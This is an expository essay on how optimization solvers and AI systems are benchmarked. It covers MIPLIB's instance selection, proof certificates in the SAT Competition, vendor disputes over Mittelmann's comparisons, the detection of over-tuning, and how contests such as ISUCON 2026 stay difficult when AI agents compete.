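Hooker proposed a *factorial design* for questions about the problems themselves. The researcher picks a few properties that might matter, such as size and density, and generates a batch of problems for every combination of their values. The problems needn't be realistic. Three sizes and two densities give six batches, and comparing the two densities at one size isolates the effect of density.

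Hooker still accepted benchmarks for finished products, and credited one series of competitions with improving how people tested their programs. Organizers claim more. EURO's *The 2026 Land-Doig MIP Competition is now open!* presents that contest as a way to foster innovation. Competitions are also useful because theory often can't predict which method will win. Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath (2021) recall in *MIPLIB 2017* that the first published comparison of linear-programming methods, in 1953, found that only trials could settle many conjectures about them. Competition results can therefore help a buyer who needs a fast solver soon, though researchers trying to build a better one learn more from experiments.

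### How MIPLIB chooses its instances

MIPLIB is the standard library of mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers started it in 1992 and have replaced it several times as solvers improved. By December 2018, the 2010 version had become too easy to show where solvers still struggled. Gleixner and colleagues took the fastest time among three commercial solvers on each of its 87 benchmark instances. The shifted geometric mean of these times fell from 36.3 seconds when the version was released in 2011 to 13.5 seconds in December 2018, on the same hardware.

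For the sixth version, MIPLIB 2017, the organizers collected 3,670 new instances from 66 people and added 2,051 submitted for the previous version. Many came from a free online service that solves users' problems. Committee members had picked the instances for earlier versions by hand. This time they began by dropping 55 of the 5,721 instances because basic simplification removed every whole-number decision from them. They then grouped instances that came from the same model. The largest group had 360 versions of one production-planning problem, which could have dominated the library.

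Next they measured 105 features of each instance, such as its size, the share of whole-number variables and the types of constraint. They also ran eight solvers on each instance to see how hard it was. They then wrote their requirements for variety and balance as mixed-integer programs and solved those to choose the instances. This produced a collection of 1,065 instances, including unsolved ones, and a benchmark set of 240 that solvers can solve in a reasonable time.

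People still had to decide which features to measure and what counted as hard. The 21-member committee included developers from nine solver teams, who know the pitfalls but also have products to sell. Each of the eight solvers was fastest on at least one instance, and Gleixner and colleagues warn against using the average result to choose a solver for a particular application.

The maintainers also track progress on the library's instances. MIPLIB 2010 classifies an instance as "easy" if a commercial solver can solve it within an hour, "hard" if it has been solved but not under those conditions, and "open" otherwise. Of the 134 instances that were open when the 2010 version appeared, 70 were still open at the end of 2018. In 2024, the maintainers moved 30 instances of the 2017 version to "easy" and recorded better solutions for 44. Because best-known values change in this way, a reported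 gap to one needs a date.

Some changes were corrections. The library had listed one instance as having no feasible solution until somebody found one. Four others went back to "open" after people found better solutions, which suggests that their reported optima were wrong.

### Certificates in the SAT Competition

Anyone can check a feasible solution, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. A faulty solver that skips part of the search may report "no solution" sooner than a correct one, and would win a race if the organizers accepted its answer without checking it.

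The SAT Competition, a regular contest between satisfiability solvers, requires a *certificate* for either answer in its main track. For "satisfiable", the certificate is a list of true and false values for the variables. For "unsatisfiable", it is a proof that a separate program can check step by step.

A proof for the four formulas above needs only one intermediate line, "*x*₁". The checker first sets *x*₁ to false. The first formula then forces *x*₂ to be true and the second forces it to be false, so *x*₁ must be true. With *x*₁ true, the third and fourth formulas contradict each other in the same way, so no solution exists. Checking requires no guessing, so the checker is much simpler than a solver and easier to trust, though real proofs can take up many gigabytes.

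Recent competitions have given each solver 5,000 seconds per problem and the checker 40,000 seconds per proof. If the checker can't confirm a proof in time, the problem counts as unsolved. A solver that gives a demonstrably wrong answer, such as "unsatisfiable" when a rival has found a solution, can't win prizes, because if it only lost a few points, a fast but faulty solver could still come first. Requiring proofs has drawbacks, since they take time to write and some useful techniques are awkward to express in the required format.

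The same idea works for optimization. Proving that the van's 26-block round is optimal means proving that no round of 25 blocks or fewer exists. The 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition, whose problems have linear constraints on true-or-false variables, uses a proof checker called VeriPB. Its steering committee fixes the rules before the contest starts, and its main rankings use PAR-2 (CRIL, 2026). Most commercial mixed-integer solvers calculate with rounded numbers and supply no proof that can be checked, so their users largely have to trust a claim of optimality.

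### The dispute over Mittelmann's benchmarks

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published solver comparisons since the 1990s. Vendors used the results in advertising and sometimes objected to them. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann (2019) recalls that the maker of Xpress asked to be left out after a comparison with its rival CPLEX in 2007. Xpress returned in 2010 under a new owner, FICO.

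The serious break came in November 2018 at the annual meeting of INFORMS, the American operations-research society, where MIPLIB 2017 also appeared. Gurobi, a third vendor, presented speedups on 99 of the 240 benchmark instances and attributed the analysis to Mittelmann. Mittelmann's own run on the full set, on a 12-core machine, gave much smaller differences:

| | Gurobi's claim, 99 instances | Mittelmann's run, 240 instances |
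|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's advantage over CPLEX | 2.69 times | 1.48 times |
| Gurobi's advantage over Xpress | 5.51 times | 2.01 times |

Gurobi was the fastest either way. The company retracted the figures on 7 November, in an announcement that Mittelmann reproduces. It admitted that it had picked the 99 instances itself, that the choice was unfair, and that Mittelmann had only produced the log files.

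FICO's *MIP Benchmarking* adds that the claim treated PAR10 scores, which include penalties for failures, as if they measured only speed. Suppose one solver fails on 5 of 99 instances and another on 15, and both solve the rest almost instantly. Their PAR10 scores would differ by a factor of about three, even though neither is faster on the instances they both solve.

IBM, which owns CPLEX, and FICO then asked Mittelmann to remove their results from all the benchmarks. FICO explained in December 2018 that public benchmarks were of limited value to its customers. Mittelmann also took down Gurobi's results, then restored some in late November 2019. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi itself left in August 2024 and that MindOpt, another solver, followed on 24 December. Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small and the administrators lacked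 the resources to validate solutions and detect over-tuning. These criticisms are reasonable, but a vendor that leaves also avoids the risk of publicly losing to its competitors.

The withdrawals have made the strongest baselines hard to identify. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2026) compares open-source solvers with a "virtual mean commercial solver", which stands in for unnamed commercial products. The virtual solver proved optimality on 180 of 233 instances, while the best open-source solver did so on 97. Buyers therefore have to test the commercial products themselves to choose between them.

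### Solvers tuned to the library

Gurobi was worried about the same over-tuning that Hooker had described, which machine learning now speeds up. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) presents software that chooses CPLEX's settings automatically. With it, CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB instances. A slightly older CPLEX had solved 195 in Mittelmann's 2018 run, though the conditions may have differed. Better settings are a real gain, but someone who chose them using these 240 public instances would need to test them on other instances to measure that gain.

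One of Mittelmann's two ways of looking for tuning is to keep some instances secret. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) compares results on 49 public linear programs with results on those 49 plus 16 undisclosed ones. On the public instances, the solver XOPT took 4.15 times as long as the leader, COPT. On all 65 it took 6.63 times as long, so its ratio on the hidden ones must have been much higher. The ratio for the open-source solver HiGHS hardly changed, at 17.0 and 17.1. XOPT's increase is only a hint of tuning, because the 16 hidden instances may be of a kind that it handles badly. For SoPlex, another open-source solver, the ratio improved from 116 to 94.

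The other way is to shuffle the rows and columns of an instance, which leaves the mathematical problem unchanged but can change the steps a solver takes. In October 2025, OptVerse, which Mittelmann labels "the AI code", came first on shuffled MIPLIB instances, and COPT took 14% longer. That shuffle dated from some time earlier, so Mittelmann made a new one and reran the test. On the new shuffle, OptVerse took 1.72 times as long as COPT and solved 210 instances to COPT's 219.

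Ordinary variation from reordering rows and columns seems too small to explain the reversal. Across all of MIPLIB 2017, FICO (2018) found a difference of about 4% between the best and worst shuffles. But the rerun also used newer versions of the solvers, so it doesn't prove that anyone had tuned OptVerse to the old shuffle.

### Counting evaluations in COCO

Researchers in black-box optimization have a measure that doesn't depend on the machine. COCO, the software platform behind the BBOB test functions, asks how many evaluations a solver needs to reach a target value. Because some runs never reach it, COCO uses

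expected running time = (evaluations in all runs, up to the target or the end of the run) / (runs that reached the target)

Suppose two runs reach the target after 200 and 400 evaluations, and a third stops after 1,000 without reaching it. The expected running time is the total of 1,600 evaluations divided by the two successful runs, or 800. A solver with an expected running time of 400 needs half as many evaluations, which is easier to interpret than a difference in final objective value. TasteVal's compute multiplier is based on the same idea, but uses processor hours instead of evaluations.

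BBOB creates many instances of each function by shifting, rotating or stretching it, so that a solver can't exploit an optimum that is always in the same place. These variants make poor test data for programs that learn to pick the right solver for a problem, which Kononova and colleagues discuss. If such a program has trained on rotated versions of the test functions, it can choose nearly perfectly using only a couple of measured features. The task becomes much harder when researchers leave whole functions out of the training data.

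### What no free lunch means for benchmarks

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which people often cite against the idea of a best solver. They proved that every search method that never repeats an input does equally well when averaged over all possible functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. If the goal is to find a 1, a search that tries any two different inputs succeeds on six of the eight functions, even if its second choice depends on the first result.

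According to *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), the theorem changed how researchers in evolutionary computation think about benchmarks. It means that winning on one set of problems is no evidence of better performance across all conceivable problems. Anyone who recommends the winner for a new problem needs a reason to think that problem resembles the ones in the set.

Even so, some solvers can still be better than others in practice, and benchmarks can still be useful. Nearly all the functions in the theorem's average are patternless lists of values. Delivery rounds have a pattern. Reversing a stretch of a round changes only two of its legs, so a small change to a good round often gives another good one. The theorem also assumes that the search uses only the function's values, whereas a mixed-integer solver can also make deductions from the constraints.

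Kononova and colleagues take the theorem to rule out the search for a single best method. But one solver could in principle be the best on every problem people actually have, so applying that conclusion to those problems requires other evidence. The MIPLIB results provide some, because each of the eight solvers won at least once.

### The 2026 Land-Doig competition

Current contests combine a race with some of what Hooker asked for. The yearly Land-Doig competition is named after Ailsa Land and Alison Harcourt (née Doig), who invented branch and bound. In 2026 the task was to write heuristics that use graphics processors to find good solutions to mixed-integer programs. The organizers' call at INFORMS particularly encouraged students who had never programmed one. NVIDIA, which makes these processors, gave registered teams cloud credits for development and $1,500 more in credits as prizes.

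A team with members from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB) won (Research-Campus Modal, 2026). Its program, CHAP, runs several heuristics at once on CPUs and GPUs, and the heuristics share complete and partial solutions through a common pool. ZIB (2026) reports that CHAP found feasible solutions for 47 of the 50 test instances, compared with 44 for Gurobi and 43 for NVIDIA's cuOpt. The lead is small, and Gurobi ran in its default mode, so it was also trying to prove optimality.

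The team also ran a version without the graphics processor. The average gap rose from 8.84% to 19.57%, and the primal integral, for which lower is better, rose from 41.84 to 72.59. This comparison is better evidence of why CHAP did well than its ranking is, although some of the difference may come from having a second processor of any kind.

### What AI evaluations have taken over

Tests of AI systems have copied the shared libraries and hidden instances of solver competitions more readily than their proofs and penalties.

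| Practice | In AI evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared libraries with published records | Adopted | CO-Bench takes most of its problems from OR-Library |
| Hidden or fresh instances | Adopted | FrontierCS 2 tests the final patch on unseen workloads |
| Changing one component at a time | Adapted | Gideoni and colleagues compare evolutionary search with plain sampling from the same model |
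| Effort needed to reach a target | Adapted | TasteVal counts processor hours, but not tokens |
| Machine-checkable certificates | Adapted | Epoch AI's verifier requires exact points on the curve; few tests ask for a proof of optimality |
| One outside judge for all entrants | Adapted | AtCoder runs every program itself, but Google DeepMind tested its own models on RE-Bench |
| Selecting instances for balance by measured features | Mostly left out | FrontierCS admitted algorithmic problems on which people clearly beat models |
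| Exclusion after one wrong answer | Mostly left out | In KernelBench, a wrong kernel costs only the credit for that task |

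## Do these tests stay difficult as AI improves?

An exam stops being useful once every candidate gets full marks. An optimization task can also have a maximum score, and a solver may already have reached it without anyone knowing. The Waterloo team found the shortest tour of the Korean bars about two months before proving it was the shortest. If the tour had been an AI test, even a better search method could not have scored higher during those months, and nobody could have been sure that this was because the tour was already optimal.

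### Three ways a test stops separating systems

First, solutions bunch near the optimum or some other limit. *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* (pirosiki, 2026) describes a team reaching such a limit while practicing on old problems from ISUCON, the web-service speed contest. A well-tuned service ends up reading everything from memory, and the benchmark program that simulates its users becomes the bottleneck. Further work on the service then barely changes the score.

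An optimization test can also continue to separate AI systems after they outperform people. Anthropic used to give job applicants a take-home test in which they had to make a program run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated machine. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* quotes the company's results. Claude Opus 4 reached 2,164 cycles after many hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 in a casual session, roughly the best that any person had managed in two hours, and 1,579 after two hours in a special harness. The last result already beats the best applicant's, so further improvement by later models would show in the cycle count but not in a comparison with applicants.

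ALE-Bench ranks AI systems against human contestants, which puts a ceiling on their results that the objective function doesn't have. An AI system that beats every human in a contest gets the human winner's performance value, whether it wins by 0.01% or by 30%.

Finally, the remaining differences can be smaller than the noise. Suppose two programs' scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, and their true averages differ by *d*. For a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, each program needs about

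runs = 8 × (σ/*d*)²

Eight runs of each program are enough to tell two programs apart if the gap between their average scores equals the standard deviation, but each program needs 800 runs if the gap is a tenth as large. A test maker can therefore overcome noise with more runs, up to a point, but no number of runs will separate two programs that have both reached the optimum.

### What the leaderboards show

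Researchers can measure progress between model generations only if they hold the harness and budget fixed, which they didn't do for the best-known results on ALE-Bench and FrontierCS. ALE-Agent clearly improved between mid-2025, when it averaged 1,879, and December 2025, when its rating was 2,592. But an average and a rating aren't comparable, and the agent's models, harness and spending had also changed.

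On FrontierCS, AdaEvolve tripled GPT-5's score without any change of model, and because the collection has grown, averages from different versions cover different problems.

Leaderboards also differ in what they measure. Epoch AI charts ALE-Bench results as average performance or contest rank, while Stanford AIMS Lab scores 102 models only on the share of their programs that are accepted, across five self-revision budgets. There, o4-mini, from April 2025, scores 0.98, and Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model from 2026, scores 0.96. If each model has one verdict per problem and budget, that difference is four programs out of 200. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, even if the programs still differ widely in quality.

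### ISUCON 2026

ISUCON has run since 2011. The latest contest was scheduled for 31 October 2026 (ISUCON, 2026), and the previous one was in December 2024, before Claude Code and Codex existed. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), a review by one of the problem setters, reports that by 2026 people who practiced on old problems were saying that coding agents could beat the original winning scores fairly quickly. The setters agreed, and worried that whoever spent the most on agents would win.

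The setters considered banning or restricting AI but allowed it without restriction, partly because they couldn't enforce a ban and partly because they felt the fastest service should win by whatever means. Instead, they changed the problem so that writing faster code, which AI does easily, would no longer be the main challenge. Contestants would have to work out how users behaved and which operations took the most time, which they couldn't do by downloading and reading the code. The setters also wanted to avoid a guessing game, so the hidden difficulties had to follow from a natural situation.

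They chose the scenario of a photo-sharing service that had spread from Asia to Europe and America. Contestants got two servers in Asia and one each in Europe and America. A router delayed traffic between regions by 100 milliseconds and limited its bandwidth. All regions shared one database in Asia, so the European and American servers had to wait for every query. Other difficulties, such as abusive users and a history of posts too large to fit in memory, were visible only in the logs or on the servers.

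The setters also left out a classic ISUCON flaw, in which a program sends a separate database query for every item on a list. Agents fix this flaw immediately, and with the regional delays it would have made the starting scores very low.

The objective function rewarded successful user actions:

score = sum of (successful actions × points per action × regional multiplier)

The multiplier was 1 for Asia and 1.5 for Europe and America. Speed also brought in more users. Each simulated day, users had to post a photo before they could see their friends' photos. A user who got through this step within 0.25 seconds invited two new people, and one who took two seconds or more invited nobody. If more than 1% of requests failed, no new users joined the next day.

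Of the 856 registered teams, 662 completed at least one benchmark run. There were 37,568 runs, averaging nearly 57 for each of those teams. The agents also gave the organizers extra work. Some of the 118 questions sent to the judges looked machine-written, and one team sent three in about eight minutes.

laiso identifies the developer of the unattended agent that won as kawasy, a former chief technology officer. pirosiki had also heard that the winning team's AI ran alone, but both accounts are second-hand. According to laiso, the harness was ordinary Claude Code in a homemade loop, with prompts for each stage and another agent to audit the work. kawasy had refined it on old ISUCON problems and on new ones written for practice. The winning service dropped the database. One server put all changes in order, and every server applied them in that order to its own copy in memory. laiso considers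 much of this design fairly classic.

*ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026) is the runner-up's own account, tagged as AI-generated. One agent read the original program and described only what the service had to do. A second agent designed a new service from that description without seeing the old code, so the original's deliberately inefficient design couldn't influence it. ichyo mostly watched and asked occasional questions.

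| Time | Score | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:16 | 3,628 | none (original program) |
| 12:28 | 92,537 | complete rewrite, with data in memory in every region |
| 13:23 | 273,384 | copying between regions given its own high-priority threads |
| 15:11 | 323,454 | invalid uploads rejected early |
| 16:18 | 394,038 | each user's login handled in the user's own region |
| 16:39 | 466,166 | login records written to disk in batches |
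| 17:54 | 475,546 | measurement code removed (final score) |

For about two hours the score stayed near 300,000 while the agents worked on processor load and the speed of posting. Then ichyo set aside the earlier analysis and had the agents start again from the logs and measurements alone. These showed that many points came from users who repeatedly logged in, browsed and logged out, and that each login spent nearly all its time waiting for other regions. Codex proposed and wrote the changes that raised the score from 323,454 to 466,166.

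The setters had expected agents to optimize the wrong things unless someone gave them the right information. The accounts of the top two teams suggest that agents could find much of that information themselves, because facts missing from the code were available on the servers. ichyo's team noticed, for example, that an image signature took 0.59 milliseconds on the Asian servers and 0.09 elsewhere, because the processors differed. pirosiki's team learned only after the contest that the servers weren't identical.

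Scores on the problem still varied widely among teams whose code came mostly from AI. pirosiki's team came 36th with 211,213 points, less than half of ichyo's total, and thought that directing the agents step by step had been too slow. *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* (ikura-hamu, 2026) describes how a team with about 127,000 points ran three separate agents and combined their best ideas, because an agent left alone can keep making small fixes and miss larger ones. Preparation, spending and human decisions contributed to these gaps along with the models, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

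Noise affected the ranking of the top teams. ichyo's unchanged code scored from 410,000 to 500,000, and only a team's last run counted. ichyo therefore calculated the expected result of continuing with the remaining runs and stopped as soon as a score beat it. Stopping one run earlier would have put ichyo in fourth place. The last six scores have a standard deviation of about 11,200, which is almost the same as ichyo's lead over the third-placed team.

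### Making a test harder again

Test makers can restore difficulty in several ways, each of which affects comparisons with earlier results.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Comparison with earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Larger instances | Solutions bunch near the optimum | Old programs can run again, though their authors tuned them for smaller inputs |
| New instances of the same kind | Leaked or overfitted solutions | Old programs can run again on equal terms |
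| Stronger baseline | Every system passes the yardstick | Old scores fall, but anyone with the raw values can recalculate them |
| New hardware | Kernels approach the old chip's limit | Old kernels need new timings and may not run at all |
| Retiring nearly solved tasks | Ties dominate the average | The new average covers harder tasks |

Tests that collect programs have an advantage over tests that collect finished objects because old programs can be rerun on new problems. An old routing program can be run on a new set of deliveries, but a packing of 26 circles can't be rerun on 27. However, larger instances may change the skill being tested. If a program has two seconds to plan routes for a hundred times as many customers, it may have time to build little more than one greedy tour, so fast code matters more than clever search.

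New instances from the same generator are no harder on average than the old ones. They reveal which programs had adapted to the old instances, but two programs that always find the optimum will still tie.

A stronger baseline can spread scores out without adding information. Suppose the fastest time the hardware allows is 50 microseconds, and two kernels take 51 and 50.5. With a baseline of 100 microseconds, SOL-ExecBench's formula gives them 0.98 and 0.99. With a baseline of 52, it gives them 0.67 and 0.80. The gap between the scores is larger, but a timing error of half a microsecond can now change a score by about as much.

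SOL-ExecBench also plans to retire problems once kernels come close to the bound. This removes ties and saves computing time. It also leaves only the problems that current systems do badly on, much as FrontierCS began with problems on which people clearly beat models. A lower average score after such a change wouldn't mean that models had become worse.

The best way to preserve a trend is to run some systems on both the old and new sets. Suppose model Y passes 90% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones. Its odds of passing are 9 to 1 on the old set and 1 to 1 on the new one, a ninefold difference. If model Z passes 80% of the new tasks, its odds there are 4 to 1, so its estimated odds on the old set are 36 to 1, a pass rate of about 97%. Indices that put tasks and agents on one scale use this idea. The calculation treats the tasks within each set as equally difficult and assumes that both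 sets test the same ability. The second assumption would be doubtful for ISUCON, whose setters deliberately moved the challenge away from writing fast code.

### Who can judge difficulty when no person leads?

Problem setters seem less and less able to write problems on which people stay ahead. AtCoder's organizers chose a problem meant to favor people for their 2026 final, and OpenAI's system still won. A harness running alone also reportedly won ISUCON. Tasks that separate AI systems from each other are easier to write. FrontierCS 2 does this. Every agent failed the same 16 of its 48 tasks, and only one agent passed more than half.

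Contests can also compare people's ways of using agents. The FlashInfer contest for GPU kernels at the MLSys 2026 conference had 245 submissions, and a University of Washington team placed first, second and third in different categories. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents wrote every line of the team's kernel code. The team used Claude Code and Codex interchangeably, so its placings don't show which is better.

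It is hard to judge how difficult such tasks are. A setter can try draft tasks on the strongest available models and keep the ones they fail, but those failures may reflect quirks of those models. A task that every system fails is especially hard to interpret. Nobody has yet shown that a passing solution exists for any of the 16 tasks in FrontierCS 2 that no system has passed. Some may be difficult, while for others the researchers' original code may already be close to the best possible. A proven bound on the best possible score could settle this, but software this complex rarely has a useful one.

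ISUCON's setters partly avoid the problem by putting the inefficiencies into the service themselves. They knew that keeping data in memory within each region would be far faster than the service they handed out, so they didn't need to be better than the contestants to know that a large improvement was possible. According to whywaita, earlier problems contained about as much work as a team could just finish in eight hours. In 2026 the setters assumed that teams could make every improvement the setters had planned for, so first place would depend on what other improvements a team found.
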